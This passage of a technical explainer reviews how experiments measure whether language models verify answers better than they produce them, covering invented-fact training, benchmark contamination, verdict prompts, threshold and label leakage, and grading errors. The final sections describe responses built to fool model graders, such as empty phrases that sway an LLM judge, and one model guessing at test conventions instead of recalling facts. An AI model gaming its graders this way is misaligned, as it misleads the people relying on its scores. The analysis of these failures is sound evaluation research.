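Experimenters use factual questions to measure memory, so the issue is how much exposure generation and verification each need. Song and colleagues found almost no gain on 3,610 trivia questions from Natural Questions, a set of search queries with short answers.

The four Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of the questions correctly. Filtering each model's answers by its own verdicts changed its accuracy by between −0.06 and 0.79 percentage points. Across all 21 models from six families, no gain reached one point, and the largest loss was 2.3 points.

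This result has two weaknesses. First, the verifiers scored answers only by the probability of the word "Correct", which is unreliable for base models. On GSM8K, this method lowered the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 14B by 5.6 points at one setting, while written verdicts raised it by 1.8. Second, the paper labels the same Natural Questions figures "top 0.8" in the main text and "top 0.2" in the appendix, so it is unclear whether the filter kept four-fifths of the answers or a fifth. If it kept four-fifths, it had little room to help, but a second filter with a fixed threshold also produced almost no improvement.

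Davidson and colleagues controlled exposure directly by teaching models made-up facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Each of the 150 facts appeared in ten differently worded sentences. They trained eight open models on these sentences, using a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The training data contained no questions. After each pass through the data, they tested whether a model could name the cure and whether it could judge a proposed one. They asked for each verdict both as "is this correct?" and as "is this incorrect?", so that a habit of saying yes wouldn't help.

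All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. The gap between the two abilities later narrowed as both approached their limits, though the smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap when training ended. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a much higher level. Larger models, and models trained longer on the invented facts, kept more of their ability to verify them.

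In a third experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence to give a different answer and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer but accepted both the new and old answers as correct, which the paper calls a "multi-verse" state. This makes sense because the training data never stated that the old answer was wrong. Such a verifier is useless for choosing between samples with the old answer and samples with the new one, even if it rejects every other wrong answer.

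However, the verification test was fairly easy. In the detailed description, the incorrect statements pair an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. A model could distinguish these from the correct statements by approving only those with two invented names. The researchers avoided wrong pairs of invented names because they thought such questions had no clear answer, but these pairs would have better tested whether a model had learned which cure belonged to which disease.

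### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Outside researchers can't control what GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3 learned, so Davidson and colleagues chose subjects that people write about to different degrees. They asked the models for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA scores and winning Mega Millions numbers from 2002 to 2024. For each year they sampled 100 trading days, 50 games and 40 lottery draws. To make incorrect candidates, they shifted the index values by up to 2%, changed scores by 1 to 10 points, and altered two of the five main lottery numbers.

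The results followed the same order as in the training experiments. For the least-covered events, models could neither produce nor verify the facts. With more coverage they could verify but not reliably produce them, and with the most coverage they could do both. Models reached this last stage earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers. Coverage is only a guess at what the training data contained, but the pattern appeared in every model tested.

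The average gap over all three subjects is much smaller once we allow for guessing. The fourth column below rescales the verdicts as before, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100.

| Model | Facts produced (%) | Verdicts right (%) | Verdicts, rescaled | Raw gap (points) | Gap after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 73 | 46 | 28 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 63 | 26 | 33 | −4 |
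| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 39 | −22 | 39 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 83 | 66 | 18 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 82 | 64 | 20 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 67 | 34 | 31 | −2 |

Davidson and colleagues report that the raw gap is wider in the smaller models, but not after rescaling. GPT 5.4 nano has the largest raw gap because it produced no correct facts, in part by often refusing to answer, and its verdicts were worse than guessing. A real gap remains for particular groups of facts, such as the 2013 basketball scores, where GPT 5.4's rescaled gap is 18 points. This agrees with their main claim that the gap appears for facts with a middle range of exposure, so an average over well-known and obscure facts can hide it.

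Similar exposure can also lead different models to make the same mistakes. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same wrong share price 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The ratio was 2.3 for basketball and 1.4 for the lottery. Using another company's model as the verifier therefore removes fewer factual errors than that model's error rate suggests.

Another test used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. Models had more trouble rejecting a song that held the same position in the previous or following week than rejecting a random song from the top ten. This resembles the multi-verse state, since the song from the neighbouring week was correct for that week.

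Some verdicts depended on guesses about the test rather than on memory of the event. Given numbers for a 2002 lottery draw, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that statements in prompts of this kind usually match their source data, and accepted the numbers. In another case, it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably fabricated.

### What the two studies disagree about

The results conflict less than they appear to, because Song and colleagues measured a verification gain in base models, while Davidson and colleagues measured a two-test difference in models further trained as assistants. Both results could be correct for the same model.

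Davidson and colleagues disagree with Song's view that checking a fact takes the same knowledge as producing it. Their tests with invented facts are good evidence against that view, even though the incorrect statements were easy to reject, because all eight models accepted facts they could not yet produce. The tests don't show that filtering would have improved the models' answers, since they did not include best-of-n selection.

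One proposed explanation for Song's result is that the models had seen the facts often enough for both generation and verification to level off. This fits poorly with the models getting fewer than half of the questions right. The explanation could still hold if the models knew almost every fact either well or not at all. Someone could settle this by sampling many answers to each question from Davidson's models partway through training, then measuring the gain from using the models' own verdicts to select among them.

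### Test labels inside the method

Experimenters can also bias the measured gap by using the correct answers to choose settings, even if neither model has seen those answers. This happens most often with the threshold for accepting an answer. Suppose a verifier is useless and its measured gain varies by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. An experimenter who tries ten independent thresholds and reports the best will find a gain of about 3 points on average. In practice, different thresholds accept mostly the same answers, so the bias is usually smaller.

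Song and colleagues compared the gap at different thresholds and reported results at the best ones. This choice could matter a lot, since four settings of the same verifier gave gaps of 4.6, 3.4, 3.8 and −6.6 points for Qwen-2 0.5B on GSM8K. Their samples were large, and the same setting was best for most models, so fitting to noise is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. They also warn that the best threshold for one task may not suit another. A user with a new task and no labels might therefore get a smaller gain than reported.

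Saad-Falcon and colleagues openly use test labels in Weaver, the combination of weak verifiers that closed most of the shortfall on GPQA Diamond. In the June 2025 version of the paper, they use known answers to 1% of the test questions, typically 5 to 10 questions, to set thresholds and to estimate how common correct answers are. Including these questions in the final score can add at most about one point, since they are 1% of the test.

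The labels' indirect effect through the thresholds is harder to judge because the paper's comparisons conflict. In one table, average accuracy over four tests is 79.0% with a fixed threshold of 0.5, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions, and 87.5% with labels for 5%. In another, labels for 1% of the questions are enough to reach 87.5%. In a third, a threshold of 0.5 gives 87.7%.

The choice of verifiers can also leak labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues left out reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training sets, which is legitimate but requires labelled questions of the same kind. They also compared rules for dropping verifiers on the test questions. On GPQA Diamond, dropping both the verifiers that accept nearly everything and those that accept nearly nothing gave 72.7%, while dropping only those that accept nearly nothing gave 60.6%. On MATH-500, dropping both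 groups did worse, giving 90.8% rather than 93.4%. Someone without test labels could choose between these rules only by relying on the estimated share of correct answers.

A more serious leak occurs in an experiment that sorts questions into groups by difficulty. A question's difficulty is the ratio of correct to incorrect answers among its samples, so computing it requires the true label of every answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call this an "oracle setting". They fitted Weaver separately to each group and searched for the best number of groups and the best thresholds.

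| Generator | Average without groups (%) | Best groups and shared thresholds (%) | Best groups and separate thresholds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 87.7 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| Llama 8B | 70.0 | 74.8 | 77.0 |

Knowing that a question is hard doesn't by itself help to choose an answer, because it lowers the estimated probability of every candidate. The benefit comes from fitting the verifiers' error rates and thresholds to questions of similar difficulty. The main text describes the grouping as part of the method, but Weaver's headline scores almost exactly match the column without groups, so the large gain on GPQA Diamond doesn't seem to depend on this leak. The extra 7 points for the smaller model do depend on it, and a user couldn't expect to get them without another way to estimate difficulty.

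### Cleaner tests

New questions are the simplest remedy, provided they were published after the training data for both the generator and the verifier was collected. They don't stay new for long. AIME 2025 was clean for Qwen2.5, but by late 2026 its problems had been public for nearly two years. It also has only 30 problems, so the standard error of a model's accuracy can be as large as 9 percentage points. A new set may also be harder than the old one, so a lower score doesn't prove contamination. It helps to compare the difficulty of the two sets using a model that shows no sign of having memorised the old one, as Wu and colleagues did with Llama.

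Removing contaminated questions from an old test takes less work than writing a new one but is less reliable. A model may have memorized an answer without memorizing the exact wording of the question, and the completion test would miss this. Later training can also hide signs of contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares detection before and after reinforcement learning, and many of the detection scores it reports are lower after the training.

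Generated puzzles provide an unlimited supply of questions, but the gap depends largely on the kind of puzzle. To check the value of a RandomCalculation expression, a model has to redo the calculation, so there is little reason to expect a gap even with uncontaminated data. Some of the problems are also easier than they look. One has the answer 8,586.00037, but a model that ignored its long middle term would get 8,586, which a grader that allows small rounding errors would accept.

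Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, and Song and colleagues tested models on four-by-four grids. Checking raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 8.8% to 25.8%, but changed that of the three smaller Qwen-2 models by less than 0.1 percentage points. Song's team suggest that most models had seen plenty of mathematical checking during training but little checking of Sudoku, and that only the largest could reason well enough to check Sudoku without that practice. They admit that they formed this explanation after seeing the results. If it is right, using a new puzzle stops models from relying on memorised answers but doesn't ensure that they have had equal practice at solving and checking. Small puzzles can also run out of new answers, since only 288 completed four-by-four Sudoku grids exist.

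Invented facts give the experimenter the most control, because the model's exposure starts at zero and every later exposure is recorded. But they require a model that the experimenter can train, and they test memory for single facts, not reasoning. Davidson and colleagues also taught their facts late in training, in short sentences that each stated the whole fact. Real facts usually appear much earlier in training, scattered through longer texts, so the amount of exposure at which the gap appears and disappears could be quite different for them.

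## How prompts, answer formats and graders change the result

Even on questions no model has seen, the size of the gap depends on how the experimenter asks for a verdict, whether the model is given a list of possible answers, and how software reads and grades the output. Changing any of these can turn a positive gap into a negative one, even with the same models.

### Four ways to ask for a verdict

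The four kinds of verdict that Song and colleagues used can give very different gaps for the same model. For the probability score, the model doesn't have to write anything. Software reads off the probability that "Correct" or "Incorrect" would come next and computes

score = P("Correct") / (P("Correct") + P("Incorrect"))

A score of 0.9 means that "Correct" is nine times as likely as "Incorrect". When the model writes its verdict, as either a mark from 1 to 10 or a yes or no, it first writes up to 50 words of justification. The tournament reduces 32 answers to one in five rounds.

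The table shows the verification gain in points when five of the models checked their own answers to GSM8K.

| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Top fifth by probability | Probability of 0.8 or more | Written yes or no | Written mark of 8 or more | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9 | −5.6 | −1.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3 | −2.0 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
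| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3 | 4.6 | −0.2 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.7 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 | −0.4 |

Qwen-1.5 32B looks better than the 14B model at checking its own answers when the method is written yes-or-no verdicts, but worse when it is a tournament. Song and colleagues tried eight combinations of method and threshold on 21 models, and 10 of the models had a positive gap under at least one combination and a negative gap under another. The negative gaps closest to zero could be noise, but the gap of −5.6 is about nine standard errors below zero.

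Written verdicts were the most dependable, giving a positive gap for every model except the smallest, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, where the gap was about zero. But they didn't always give the largest gap. For Qwen-1.5 7B, keeping the top fifth of answers by probability added 7.4 points, while written yes-or-no verdicts added 4.1. The effect of the probability method also varied more across questions, with a standard deviation of 16 points compared with 6. When Song and colleagues trained the model on answers selected by probability, the gap fell almost to zero after one round.

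The methods in the columns differ in how many answers they keep, as well as in the kind of verdict they use. Taking the top fifth keeps one answer in five, a five-round tournament keeps one in 32, and a yes-or-no verdict keeps however many the model accepts. These differences may explain some of the variation across a row.

### Moving the threshold again

A threshold can keep either a fixed share of the answers to each question or every answer above a fixed score. Small changes to a fixed score can greatly raise or lower the measured gap. When Song and colleagues raised the required probability from 0.7 to 0.8, the gap for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 6.0 points to 0.9, but the gap for Qwen-1.5 7B rose from 3.7 to 6.1.

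The gap was much less sensitive to the threshold when models gave written marks. Raising the threshold from 8 to 9 changed the gap by less than half a point for 20 of the 21 models. This is probably because the models marked their own work generously. The most common mark was 10 for every model whose marks Song and colleagues plotted, so the ten-point scale worked much like a yes-or-no verdict.

A fixed score can also reject every answer to a question, so the experimenter needs a rule for that case. Suppose this happens on ten of the medium questions in the invented test. If the system picks one of its answers at random, it gets four of the ten right on average. If the experimenter counts all ten as wrong, the measured gain is four points lower.

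### One model, several verdicts

The methods also score individual answers differently. For Qwen-1.5 7B, the written mark and the written yes or no had a correlation of 0.18. The probability score had a correlation of 0.39 with the written mark and 0.24 with the written yes or no. No pair of methods correlated above 0.49 in any model that Song and colleagues plotted.

Chance explains some of this, because each answer got only one written verdict. But when 64 verdicts were sampled per answer, the larger models' verdicts hardly varied for most answers, and the correlations for Qwen-1.5 72B were still only 0.42 to 0.44.

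The prompts also set different criteria. The yes-or-no prompt instructs the model to judge only the final answer. The 1-to-10 prompt reserves a 10 for solutions with a correct answer and a correct derivation, but has no rule for a correct answer with a faulty derivation. A model could reasonably give such a solution a 5, which a threshold of 8 would reject, even though the solution should be accepted under the yes-or-no prompt.

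Combining two methods may help if they make different mistakes. Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed several filters. For Qwen-1.5 7B, the gap was 7.5 points with the probability score alone, 4.0 with the yes-or-no verdict alone, and 9.0 when both were required. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, requiring all three kinds of verdict gave a gap of 3.0 points, less than the 4.3 from the probability score alone.

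The examples in a prompt can also affect the result. Most of these models failed to improve their answers to four-by-four Sudoku puzzles by checking them. The paper prints an example of a Sudoku check that misreads three of the 16 cells and so misses that the solution changed two of the given numbers. The check still correctly rejects the solution, because the solution contains another mistake. But if the models saw the example in this form, it showed them a faulty way to check, which might have contributed to the weak results.

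A figure such as −5.6 or 3.2 therefore describes Qwen-1.5 14B together with a particular prompt, a way of extracting the verdict and a rule for using it, not the model alone. A study of what the model can do should try several methods and report the range. If one method is going to be deployed, that method is the one to measure.

Comparisons can depend less on the prompt than the individual figures do. Zhou and colleagues tried three verification prompts: one asked the model to identify mistakes, one asked it to solve the problem first, and one asked it to grade the solution step by step as a mathematics teacher. The effects of question difficulty and generator strength described earlier appeared with all three.

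### Picking, judging and answering

An experimenter can have a model answer a question freely, judge one proposed answer, or pick an answer from a list. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model that judged single answers perfectly could always pick correctly from a list by testing each option. But a model that picks correctly from a list may still misjudge a single answer, because it can rely on one of the listed options being right, while a single proposed answer may be wrong.

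In a stricter version of judging, a model gets credit for a question only if it accepts the right option and rejects all the wrong ones. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct options and 10% of incorrect ones, with each judgment independent of the others. To pick one option from a list, software chooses at random among those the verifier accepts, or among all of them if it accepts none.

| Task | Score with four options (%) | Score with ten options (%) |
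|---|---|---|
| Judge one candidate | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Pick one option from the list | 79.2 | 59.0 |
| Judge every option correctly | 65.6 | 34.9 |

If the same model answers 70% of the questions correctly without options, its raw two-test difference is 20, 9 or −4 points with four options and 20, −11 or −35 points with ten. The model's ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one is the same in every case.

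Chandak and colleagues compared the formats using Qwen2.5-7B and the hardest MATH problems. The model scored much higher when picking from a list than when answering freely. When it had to judge every option correctly, it scored about 50%, close to the 52% for free answers, so comparing only the averages would show almost no gap.

The model didn't always succeed on the same questions in both formats, though. Agreement between judging every option and answering freely was only 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Given the two averages, this implies that the model succeeded in only one format on about 28% of the questions: it answered roughly 15% correctly without judging all their options correctly, and did the reverse on about 13%. Some of these differences would appear between any two runs of a model, but averages can hide a lot of disagreement.

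### Clues in the options

A list of options can give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on questions it had not trained on.

| Test | Options | Score from guessing (%) | Score without the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50 | 83 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4 | 25 | 39 |
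| GoldenSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 4 | 25 | 93 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 10 | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 10 | 51 |

Adding more options doesn't necessarily make it harder for a model to answer without seeing the question. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options for MMLU questions, increasing the number of options from four to ten. This made guessing much less successful, but the score without the question rose from 39% to 41%. Machine-written wrong answers may be easier to recognise as a group.

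Some of the clues are obvious to a person. In a biology question about cell components, the right option lists six components and is much longer than the others. Another question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The right answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. The right option, "0", is the only one of the ten that doesn't end in "J/K". Without the options, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 2.89 J/K, which is the change for the gas alone.

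These clues are a kind of answer-format leakage, in which the form of the question, the options or the required output reveals the correct answer. The table shows that the clues exist but doesn't measure how much ordinary models use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can also see the question may ignore the clues. However, a better classifier might find clues that Qwen3-4B missed.

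Clues in the answer options can create a gap where none exists. In the invented test, the model answers 58 of the 100 questions correctly. Suppose we add three wrong options to each question, and the model still gets those 58 right but picks at random on the other 42. It would average 58 + 42/4 = 68.5 correct answers. Rescaling for guessing as before gives 58, so there is no gap. If clues in the options let the model pick correctly on half of the other 42 questions instead of a quarter, it would get 79 right, or 72 after rescaling, and the 14-point gap would come entirely from those clues.

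Clues in the answer options can also hide a gap if the generator sees the options, as it did when Zhou and colleagues used MMLU-Pro. In the example above, pass@1 would then be 79% too, and the two tests would show no difference. A verifier could add at most 21 points instead of 42. If it followed the same clues as the generator, it would also accept mistakes caused by misleading clues.

Some multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of the following is correct?", don't make sense without their options. Without the options, many others leave open how specific the answer should be or have several good answers. If an experimenter counts those as failures to produce an answer, the gap will look too large.

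Chandak and colleagues had two people check which questions could be answered without the options and had only one correct answer. In GPQA Diamond, 126 of the 198 questions passed. Models scored more than 20 points lower on those questions without the options, so ambiguity doesn't explain the whole difference between formats. In MMLU-Pro, similar filtering removed a large share of the law, psychology and history questions, so a gap measured on the remaining questions is weak evidence about those subjects.

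### Answers that the software can't read

Grading software usually looks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box or after a set phrase. If the model puts a correct answer somewhere else, the software may mark it wrong. A verifier can then produce a gain by checking only the format.

Suppose the software can't read one in ten correct answers to the invented test but can read all the wrong ones. Suppose also that the "verifier" accepts any answer the software can read, without checking the mathematics, and that the generator keeps producing answers until one passes.

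| Treatment of unreadable answers | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Accuracy after filtering (%) | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 52.2 | 56.7 | 4.5 |
| Discard them | 56.7 | 56.7 | 0 |
| Have a person read them | 58.0 | 56.7 | −1.3 |

This filter throws away only correct answers, so it makes the system slightly worse. But if the experimenter counts unreadable answers as wrong, the filter seems to add 4.5 points. If wrong answers were unreadable as often as correct ones, the filter would have no real effect but would seem to add 5.8 points.

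Real verifiers may judge answers partly by their format. In two of their written prompts, Song and colleagues tell the model to treat an answer as wrong if it lacks a particular phrase, and in their tournament prompt they tell it to prefer answers that include one. Some of the gaps they measured could therefore come from format. Format could also partly explain why Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators' errors are easier to catch, since one of the obvious errors they counted was failing to give a final answer.

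Training on the accepted answers can make the effect larger. Qwen-1.5 7B was right 53.2% of the time, and filtering by its own yes-or-no verdicts added 4.1 points, so a model that perfectly imitated the accepted answers would score about 57%. After one round of training, the 7B model scored higher than that, and so did the 14B model. Song and colleagues found that the extra improvement came from format. Before training, a lenient rule for extracting answers gave a higher score than the strict one, and after training the two rules agreed. In the example above, a model that learned to write every answer readably would go from 52.2% to 58%, beating the filtered 56.7% without improving at mathematics.

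Lu and colleagues discard any output without a boxed answer. This keeps a format check from counting as verification, but it can also remove the hardest questions. Suppose the generator runs out of tokens on every attempt at the 20 hard questions. Counting those attempts as wrong gives a pass@1 of 57%, while discarding them leaves 80 questions and a pass@1 of 71.3%. Our usual verifier would gain 11.2 points if the attempts were counted as wrong and 14.0 if they were discarded. If models differ in how often they fail to box an answer, discarding those outputs also means that the models' scores cover different sets of questions.

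Verdicts can also be unreadable, for example when a verifier reaches its length limit before producing a decision. Zhou and colleagues count such a verdict as half an acceptance because it gives no information either way. If one in ten of the same verifier's verdicts is unreadable, its recall drops from 90% to 86% and its false positive rate rises from 30% to 32%. The gain on a medium question then falls from 26.7 points to 24.2.

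Discarding the unreadable verdicts would leave the gain at 26.7. Treating them as rejections would do the same if the generator can keep sampling, because this lowers both rates in the same proportion. Counting them all as acceptances would reduce the gain to 22.1. The half-acceptance rule is a reasonable way to penalize a verifier for failing to decide, but it mixes that failure with errors of judgment. Reporting the share of unreadable verdicts separately would let readers distinguish the two.

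### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Most of these experiments grade only the final answer, but the verifier may also be told to assess the reasoning. Lu and colleagues ask the verifier to consider whether the reasoning is "sound and logical", then score its verdict by whether the final answer matches the reference. A verifier that rejects a correct answer because the reasoning is flawed has followed its instructions but is marked wrong.

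When answers are graded only on their final result, a verifier loses recall for rejecting correct answers with flawed reasoning. The size of this loss depends on how common such answers are. Suppose that 90% of the 580 correct answers to the invented test have sound reasoning, close to what Brown and colleagues found on GSM8K, and that a verifier detects every flaw. It accepts 522 answers and rejects the other 478, including 58 whose final results are correct. Its measured recall is 90%, although it has judged every solution correctly.

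With many samples, rejecting correct answers reached by luck lowers final accuracy very little, because the generator will usually produce another correct answer with sound reasoning. Accuracy falls more if the lucky answers are all to the same questions. Suppose the generator reaches the right answer only by luck on ten of the hard questions. The verifier would reject every attempt at those questions. If the system then picked an answer at random, its overall accuracy would level off at about 90.5%, compared with 100% for a verifier that checked only the final answer.

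Grading by final answer favours a verifier that solves the problem again and compares answers over one that reads the solution. This makes it harder to measure checking separately from solving. An experimenter can at least make the instructions match the grading, as Song and colleagues do with their yes-or-no prompt. For a verifier meant to check proofs or scientific work, where a correct answer reached by luck has little value, it would be better to pay people to grade the reasoning in a sample of solutions.

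### When the grader is wrong

Automatic graders also reject correct answers that they can parse. Under exact matching, for example, "1/2" doesn't match "0.5". Suppose a grader wrongly rejects a random 10% of the correct answers in the invented test. It then marks 478 answers as wrong, 58 of which are correct. A perfect verifier accepts those 58, so its measured false positive rate is 12% even though it makes no mistakes. The measured rate for our usual verifier rises from 30% to 37%.

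Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid this in mathematics by rechecking every answer that their main grading program couldn't read or marked wrong. They used three other string-matching programs and also had GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-72B compare the answer with the reference answer. This should recover many correct answers, but it can only raise measured accuracy, because answers the first program accepted aren't rechecked. If one acceptance were enough, and each of the five extra graders independently passed 1% of wrong answers, together they would pass almost 5%.

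Language models that grade without a reference answer tend to be too lenient. Chandak and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged answers on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. Using such a judge as ground truth inflates pass@1, and using the same judge as the verifier also inflates the verifier's measured precision. If our usual verifier also did the grading and gave the same verdicts both times, it would mark 648 of the 1,000 answers as right, so pass@1 would appear to be 64.8%. Every answer it accepted as verifier would also be graded as right, so its precision would appear to be 100% instead of the true 80.6%.

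When given a reference answer, even the small Qwen3-4B agreed with human graders on these two tests nearly as well as the graders agreed with each other. Chandak and colleagues also found no sign that these models favoured their own answers when given a reference. But they didn't test answers designed to fool the grader, such as a response that lists several possibilities in the hope that one will match.

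A response may not even need a plausible answer to get a high score. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes judges that empty phrases can sway. Responses with such phrases might be rare in ordinary sampling, but a search over more samples is more likely to find one. If one response in a thousand contained a phrase that always got the top score, the chance of finding one would be 1% among ten samples and 63% among a thousand. If the judge were the verifier, selection accuracy would fall as the number of samples grew, but it would seem to rise if the same judge were also the grader.
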